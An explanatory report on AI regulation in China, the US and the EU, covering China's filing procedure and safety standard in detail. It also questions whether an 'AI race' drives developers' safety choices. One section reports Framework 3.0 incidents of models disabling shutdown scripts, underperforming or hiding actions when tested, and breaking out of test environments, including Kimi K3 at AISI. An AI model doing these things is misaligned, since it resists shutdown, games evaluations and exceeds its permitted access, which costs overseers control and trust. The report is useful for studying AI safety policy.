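# How China, the United States and the European Union regulate private AI developers, and whether "AI race" describes what drives those developers' safety decisions

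## What does it mean to say that China and the West are in an AI race?

People often describe the development of artificial intelligence as an "AI race" between China and the West that one of them will win. American officials treat this race as a premise of policy. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Private companies, however, build almost all of the systems involved, so the idea of a race implies that a company that spends time on safety makes its country fall behind.

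Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) soon warned the US Senate that restrictions at home would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American systems using what looked like a small fraction of their computing power. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, adopted the phrase "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

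*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and ordinary internet users in China and the United States talked about DeepSeek. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu celebrated it too, but pointed out that it still depended on software from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

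In talk of an AI race with China, "the West" mainly means the United States. American politicians describe Europe either as an ally to win over or as a warning, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives examples of both. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance cautioned Europeans against partnering with authoritarian regimes. That May, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would not beat China by imposing "European-style regulations" on its developers. The European Commission has its own goal of making Europe a global leader in AI.

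### The developers and their regulators

A developer is a company that trains AI models, not one that only builds products on them. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The five leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris.

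DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are young Chinese companies devoted to AI. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiles their founders as the people leading the country's top AI firms. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet companies that also train models. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service and makes the Qwen models, ByteDance created TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao, and Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat. The field is less settled than the American one. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Three more large companies from other parts of the technology industry have since started to train language models. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic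 Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same.

China's main internet and AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), assesses public AI services before launch. In the United States, a few states have passed binding laws on frontier developers, and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests those developers' models, but there is no single AI regulator. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, including American and Chinese companies that offer their models there.

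The legal scholar Anu Bradford sorts the three systems by what drives them: the state in China, individual rights in Europe and, historically, the market in the United States. The head of an AI company cited her scheme at one of the Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines.

### Rules, standards and open models

A regulator can step in before a model reaches the public or after it has done harm. Rules that apply before release require the developer to run tests, hand over documents or wait for approval. Under China's filing procedure, for example, the CAC assesses and records a public generative AI service before launch. Such rules vary considerably in strictness. Abiri recounts that in 2023 the Chinese authorities dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept the security assessments and the filing of algorithms.

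Rules that apply after harm let the developer release when it likes and hold it responsible for what follows, through lawsuits, fines or orders to withdraw the product. They help less when the damage is irreversible or more than any company could pay for. Complaints that regulation loses the race are mostly about rules that apply before release, because those rules delay it.

A government can punish a company that breaks a binding law. A company adopts a voluntary standard because customers, investors or officials want it to, and can usually drop it later. American developers have lobbied over which of the two should apply to them. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between federal agencies and industry, and warned that state laws could harm the economy and national security.

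The last distinction is between closed and open-weight models. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers improve. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, add safeguards or shut the service down. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and no regulator can recall the copies. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards, a danger that Anthropic stresses in *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition with China.

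Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that most leading Chinese models are open and most top American ones are closed. The Chinese companies give models away to attract users, then charge for support and related services. According to Anthropic, they are starting to keep their best models to themselves. That is at most a tendency so far, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in July 2026 and the model climbed the worldwide rankings of open models, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026).

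### Four contests under one name

People use "AI race" to mean at least four different contests, and only one of them has anything like a finish line.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The case for treating the contest to build it as a sprint rests on a feedback loop. AI systems already help build the next generation of AI. If a system became good enough at that work, each version could produce a better one faster, and a lead of months might grow into one that no rival could close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the political effect of this idea. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The paper also describes three dangers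 of such a sprint: the other side may win, the sprint may start a war, and it may end in loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer notes, so a Chinese document that uses it may mean something much more ordinary than AI that matches people.

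A second contest is over which country spreads AI fastest through its factories, hospitals, schools and offices, and whose technology the rest of the world adopts. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls this a "diffusion marathon" and argues that Washington has been preparing for the wrong contest. But David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, did define winning in terms of adoption, as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. China's "AI Plus" policy likewise promotes the use of AI across science, manufacturing, education and health care. A country makes progress in this contest when foreign companies use its models. The head of Airbnb, for instance, said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

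Armed forces compete as well. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "speed wins", and has said the country must accept the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not fully share their users' aims. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the order as an example of race thinking at its most literal. China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in 2023 that AI would change warfare, but urged states not to seek military hegemony through it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A military advantage from AI lasts until the other side copies or counters it.

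Finally, companies compete for customers and investment, including with firms in their own country. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", with Anthropic in front and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Brookings, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese developers raise less, but DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent, according to press reports summarised in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

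Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the competition differently, into five races. It separates adoption at home from the contest to supply the world's chips, data centers and standards, and adds a "race to the bottom" in which competitors cut corners on safety. That last race has no prize and is a possible side effect of the others. Which of them causes it matters a great deal for policy. The races are also hard to separate in practice, since one model can serve a bank, an army and a laboratory.

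Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but it cautions that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without sliding into permanent confrontation.

### Four claims to test

The idea that an AI race explains how developers treat safety combines four claims. The following sections test them against official plans, a formal model and developers' recorded decisions.

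1. Each bloc is a unit whose state steers its developers.
2. Both blocs are heading for the same goal.
3. The foreign rival is what chiefly presses developers to save on safety.
4. Stricter rules at home hand the lead to the other side.

One claim could be true and the other false. A government might control its companies tightly and steer them towards factory robots instead of AGI, which would support claim 1 and count against claim 2. Speeches about the race are weak evidence, because the speakers often gain from it. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

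Claim 1 is often left unstated. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, for example, named the Chinese Communist Party, rather than DeepSeek or Alibaba, as the competitor "determined to overtake us by 2030". Claim 1 holds only if Beijing can direct what Chinese developers build and release, and Western governments have similar control over theirs. Cases where a company's interests conflict with its government's wishes are a good test of that control. The evidence on claim 2 is in what governments plan and what they and the companies fund.

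Claim 3 depends on the word "chiefly". Anthropic argued in May 2026 that if Chinese and American developers were closely matched, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to a different cause, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute (Amodei, 2026). Both pressures may be real. When a company shortens its safety tests, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it was responding to a Chinese developer, an American competitor or its need for funding, so testing the claim requires evidence of which one prompted the change.

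Politicians use claim 4 more than the others. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that "China will overlap" the United States if Washington starts to regulate AI development (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows developers considerably, and that being ahead does more for national security than the safeguards given up for it. Amodei also disputes the claim and proposes pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, but not stopping. Amodei argues that if developers coordinated their pacing, they would gain time for safety work and the United States would keep its lead. Whether a country can regulate AI and stay ahead depends largely on how far ahead it is, how much a given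 rule slows its developers, and whether the other side slows down too.

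## What must a company in China do to release an AI model?

A company in China must go through a state procedure before it opens a chatbot to the public, but not before it trains a model or uses one internally. The government is still preparing a general AI law, so developers' duties currently come from several narrower sets of rules. The main set is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, has an English version.

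Lantern, a hypothetical startup in Beijing, has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to anyone in mainland China.

### Which services must file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This means the service could shape what people think or help to organize them. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone easily fits it, so Lantern has to file.

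Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Lantern could train a far larger model for research, and a bank could run a model for its own staff, without filing anything under the Measures. A chatbot that served only users abroad would also be exempt. But selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, counts as providing a service.

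The rules for open-weight models are less clear, because the Measures regulate services and no article covers putting a model's weights online for download. On a plain reading, the duties apply to whoever uses those weights to run a public service in China. This is a large gap, since most leading developers in China publish their weights.

### From algorithm filing to launch

Lantern's first step is the algorithm filing, a requirement that predates ChatGPT. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces it to March 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend news, videos and products. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (text, voices and images made by software) extended the requirement to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. If Lantern licensed its model to a video app, Lantern and the app's operator might both have to file.

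Lantern next does a security self-assessment, checking its training data, model and safeguards against a national standard. It then submits the generative AI filing through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC records the service once the procedure is complete. Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing. The CAC runs the separate generative AI filing on the basis of the Measures as a whole.

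Lantern can expect to wait about two months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the average had fallen to that level and credited one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, 216 models had completed filing in the city, more than anywhere else in China.

If Lantern had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it would have needed only a registration, which the local office handles by itself. In either case, the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) requires a live service to display the name of its model and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page.

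### What the safety test measures

The national standard, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in early 2024. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* shows that the list of 31 risks in five categories goes back to a draft of that document. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

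| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to mental health | 20 |
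| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

All 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. Loss of control comes under a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

To test its chatbot, Lantern writes at least 2,000 questions. Its staff judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them by hand, and software judges the answers to another sample of the same size. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model that gave 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 would pass. This pass rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. To deal with the remaining unacceptable answers, Lantern relies on other safeguards, such as software that screens what users type. It must also suspend users who keep entering prohibited material.

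A model could score well on that test by refusing every sensitive question, so Lantern needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The other holds questions it should answer, including some on China's system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse at most 5 percent. The testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. If they draw 300, 16 wrong responses in either sample are enough to fail the model.

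The standard also covers training data. If more than 5 percent of the material from a website or other source is illegal or "unhealthy", Lantern may not train on that source. It has to filter everything it uses, and a manual check of at least 4,000 items must then find 96 percent of them acceptable. Lantern also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting prohibited content and updates it every week.

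It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply these numbers. The 90 percent pass rate is in the body of the standard, while the refusal rates and question bank sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. In an introductory note, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures in an industry with "cutthroat competition" and frequent new models, but it cites no company that fell short. Lantern still has good reason to comply while it waits for its filing.

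That pressure weakens after the launch. Under the standard, Lantern should repeat its own assessment after each important update. Developers update their models often, but the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. They may be filing new versions as new services, or they may not be reporting most updates.

### Duties after the launch

Once the chatbot is running, Lantern must label the images and videos the chatbot generates. Rules in force since September 2025 require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that software can detect. Under Article 9 of the Interim Measures, Lantern is also legally responsible as a producer of online content, as though it had written the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot produces something illegal, Lantern must stop the output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report it to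 the authorities.

Officials may later inspect the service, and Lantern must then explain where its training data came from, how its staff labeled the data and how its algorithms work. It must also give the inspectors technical help. For violations, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

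Foreign companies cannot avoid these requirements by serving Chinese users from abroad, because the CAC can have a non-compliant service blocked. Apple completed filing for its Apple Intelligence service on iPads and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline alongside Yicai's *133 Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026).

### The size of the register

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748 by the end of that year. Local offices had registered 435 applications by then, 330 of them in 2025.

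Only 48 services filed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026) reported totals of 988 filings and 598 registrations by the end of June. By October 31, the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's latest notice. So more services filed in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the number of registered applications more than doubled.

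The register lists services of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the number of frontier developers. The latest batch includes three assistants that run on phones and one companion chatbot.

### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC polices AI products mostly through campaigns. The first phase of one campaign, against the misuse of AI applications, dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July issue of *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Fewer than 1,600 services and applications had filed or registered by the end of June, so most of the products in the campaign can't have been on the register, though some may not have needed to be.

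Regulators also enforce the labeling rules. In February the CAC acted against false information that people had spread without marking it as AI-generated, according to the firm's *AI Monthly* for that month (2026). The market regulator also publicized five cases of unfair competition involving AI that month.

The headline results of the CAC's campaign are numbers of products and posts, and they include no fines on named developers. For a company like Lantern, losing its service is a more realistic threat than a fine. App stores and advertising can make a small product profitable within weeks, so removal may deter a serious developer much more than someone who can relaunch the same product under another name.

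### New rules for companions and agents

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025 (Merits & Tree, *AI Monthly*, 2025), and the changes took effect on January 1, 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives Lantern no new task. The amendment also raises fines, which matters more to a developer because the Interim Measures refer regulators to this law for penalties. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a serious amount for a startup but not for Alibaba.

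If Lantern gave its chatbot a personality and sold it as a friend or partner, it would have to follow additional rules. The CAC published a draft on such human-like services in December 2025 and announced the final text with four other departments on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect in July. The draft made companies responsible for safety throughout a service's life. The final version keeps that duty and applies it to deployment, operation, upgrades and termination, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). It also restricts companies from passing records of users' conversations to third parties, which matters commercially because advertisers would pay for some of what people tell a companion.

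China has so far regulated AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or writing software, more lightly. In May 2026, Chinese authorities issued opinions on agents. Opinions are policy documents that guide ministries and local governments, and a regulator can't fine a company for breaking them. The older rules still apply to agents, so if Lantern's agent generates text for the public and could influence opinion, it needs a filing like any other service.

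### Who pays when a chatbot causes harm

If a service with a filing number harms someone, a court may still have to decide who pays. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued *Opinions on Lawfully Hearing AI Disputes* (2026), which gives judges 24 points of guidance on interpreting existing law, mainly the Civil Code.

Its default rule is liability for fault, which means a company has to pay only if it did something wrong or failed to take reasonable care, unless a law expressly provides otherwise. Judges should consider how the AI system was used, how autonomously it worked, and what the company did, and could technically have done, to prevent the harm. Physical products come under product liability instead, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was not careless. In Legal Daily's *Translating Rules* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang explains that this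 applies to self-driving cars because they can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly outputs information.

Suppose Lantern's chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person. The victim can send Lantern a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. Lantern is liable for the damage if it ignores the notice, but probably not if it promptly stops the chatbot from repeating the claim. If a user deliberately tricked the chatbot into making the claim, the user is liable, and Lantern is also liable only if it fails to act on a notice. Chinese courts had previously disagreed about whether companies are liable for such "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026) mentions one case in which the company was found not liable and another, over an invented criminal charge, in which it was.

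Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended the notice rule in CCTV News's *Who Is Liable When AI Content Infringes?* (2026). He said that a company cannot foresee everything users will type, and that chatbots produce too much text for anyone to check it all in advance. His argument is in some tension with the CAC's rules, which require Lantern to test its model before launch and hold it responsible for the output as its producer. In practice, a Chinese developer faces more risk from the regulator than from private lawsuits.

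Judges may exempt a developer from liability for code modules offered free and open source if the developer has disclosed their functions and security risks, according to People's Court Daily's *People First, AI for Good* (2026). Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the reasoning in CCTV News's *AI Disputes Now Have a Yardstick* (2026), saying that a developer who has released something openly can't control what others do with it. The exemption appears in the part of the guidance on intellectual property and refers to code, so its value to a company that publishes model weights will depend on later cases.

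Shen also said that the biggest argument during the drafting was over whether rules would hold back the technology. He thought that failing to develop would be the greatest danger. American opponents of AI regulation reason similarly. The worry seems to have influenced the drafting in China, since Shen presents both the fault rule and the open-source exemption as ways to keep companies innovating.

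### Is filing a license?

On paper, the filing is not a permit, because Chinese law distinguishes putting something on record from granting permission. Article 23 of the Interim Measures mentions permits separately, for services that need one under another law, and the authorities dropped a proposal for blanket licensing in 2023. Officials in Beijing also seem to want companies to complete the filing, since they offer personal guidance and advertise shorter waiting times. More than 1,200 services are on the register, so the procedure clearly does not limit the market to a few selected companies.

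In practice Lantern would notice little difference. It can't properly open its chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted the filing, and the two-month wait suggests that officials examine what they receive, since a simple notification would take days. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists the procedure under "Authorisation, registration and licensing". Many filings have succeeded, but the CAC publishes only the completed ones, so outsiders don't know how many companies it turned away or how many gave up, and can't tell how demanding the review is.

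Filing works as a license to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, although many small products evidently operate without it. But Lantern needs no approval to train a model of any size, and the tests would reveal little about a model's more dangerous abilities.

Chinese developers already face a check before release and have still stayed competitive, which complicates the argument that domestic rules let foreign rivals take the lead. They may have kept up partly because the wait delays less of their work than it seems to. While Lantern's filing is pending, the company can sell its chatbot abroad and keep training its next model.

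## Do China's rules cover AI that escapes human control?

China has no binding rule specifically for AI that escapes human control. The tests that a chatbot must pass before filing cover the content of its answers, and a company can train a model or use one internally without showing it to any regulator. Officials have written about the danger since 2024, though, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that a standards committee has updated every September. President Xi Jinping addressed the subject in July 2026. Observers disagree about whether any of this will lead to legal obligations for developers.

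### Who writes the Framework

The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which also produced the document behind the chatbot test. It works under the guidance of the CAC and has released each version during China's annual cybersecurity week. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the national computer emergency response center organized the work on version 2.0, and that the acknowledgments list universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology center to help draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). Both the regulator's staff and companies it regulates have therefore contributed to the framework.

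The Framework is not law. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

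TC260 has already done some of this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry out the Framework. Standards on labeling AI-generated content were in force by September 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

### From a future scenario to recorded incidents

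In 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It wrote in version 1.0 of its Framework that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. In version 2.0, it added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governance principles. It also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

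A year later the committee was writing about things that had already happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unexpected behavior among the ordinary flaws of models, next to false statements and weak safeguards. A model may take system permissions without authorization, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

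- Models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task.
- Models deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, when they detected a test.
- Models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 does not name the models. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can predict and control.

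This change makes the Framework more useful to a regulator, because a laboratory can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, while nobody knows how to test a model for self-awareness. TC260 could therefore turn parts of Version 3.0 into a standard, which it could not have done with the 2024 scenario.

### Weapons and open-weight models

Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI could help malicious users obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In a version 2.0 passage quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, TC260 explained that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of such weapons, and that search tools connected to a model can supply more. Terrorists could then learn to design, make and use the weapons.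 The committee called for keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. Developers could do this today, but the pre-launch test would not show whether they had, because its 31 risks do not include weapons knowledge.

In September 2026 the CAC also flagged both biological risks from AI and loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. Version 3.0 also has a section on cyberattacks. In one of its scenarios, which combines misuse with loss of control, an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, starts an attack by itself and causes a large incident without warning.

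Open-weight models are the most awkward subject for Beijing because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. TC260 warned that defects in an open model spread to everything others build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed better assessment of how defects spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

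In version 3.0, TC260 describes weaknesses in both open and closed models. Open models' safeguards can be removed, while closed models depend entirely on their developers for safeguards and are hard for outsiders to audit. A presenter on CCTV News said that version 3.0 also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. As the presenter described them, these red lines apply to a model's users, but the step that can't be undone is the developer's decision to publish it.

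### What China's leaders have said

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the first time he had attended the event. He said that with AI advancing so fast, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

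Two months later, TC260 put that list into version 3.0 almost word for word. The committee had already adopted its principle on preventing loss of control ten months before the speech, so the idea seems to have started with the experts and returned to them with the leadership's backing. Officials who want stricter rules can now cite Xi, but the speech itself placed no duty on any company.

Other senior officials had said similar things. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 about reckless competition among countries. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected these statements as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. Most were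 made at international meetings, where a government risks little by calling for joint control.

Until recently, the subject seemed to get less attention within China. In November 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, proposed emergency procedures that included halting risky experiments and model deployments. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Compared with those summaries, Xi's speech was a real change, although he too was addressing an international audience.

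Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised a different danger on September 13, 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out. He wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials who call for more of it may mean different things. Chen seems concerned about foreign AI that attacks China, which is a separate problem from a model that its own developer cannot stop. Beijing could respond by building better defenses and stronger Chinese models, without restricting its own developers.

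### A safety institute without powers

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Yi Zeng, who have all spoken publicly about the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit such experts with creating it and say it faces substantial challenges within China.

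CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, and much of its visible work is bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted a meeting in Shanghai where several Chinese research institutions released voluntary safety commitments for companies. The technology news site IT Home reports that the new commitments added the prevention of frontier risks to an earlier set from December 2024.

The association cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot inspect a developer's records, delay a release or order a change. The CAC's authority covers only services offered to the public, so the published AI rules do not assign anyone to check unreleased models for signs that people could lose control of them.

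CnAISDA may also be losing its international role. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260 mentions the new organization in version 3.0, under its principle on international cooperation.

### The case that rules are coming

People who think Beijing takes loss of control seriously can point out that in two years the subject moved from a speculative passage in a technical text to a governance principle, and then to a speech by the head of state. The May 2026 opinions on agents also list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

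Bloomberg reported in early November 2026 that China was planning safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment. Including development is important because the standards would then apply before public launch. They might be officially voluntary and still have force, as the chatbot test does.

A national AI law could go further, but it has no firm timetable. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and the legislature's later plans were vaguer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, but such research can go on for years before a government publishes a bill.

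Legal scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts of an AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of them, wants the State Council to have the power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Concordia AI notes that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers that the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

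### The case that content still comes first

Skeptics can point to the law as it stands. Sheehan and Singer say China's binding AI rules are meant mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. The standards TC260 finished after version 1.0 fit this pattern, since they deal with labels and the content of answers. Even in version 3.0, the committee calls innovation the first priority.

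China's means of testing models are also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC center that helped draft version 3.0, said that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed, according to CNR's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). A researcher from the other drafting body described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, all of which would need good tests to be effective.

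The skeptics' most quotable evidence is a November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps set national AI standards. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated the severity of losing control over AGI very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low, which made this risk a "medium-low" priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely, even though they do less damage.

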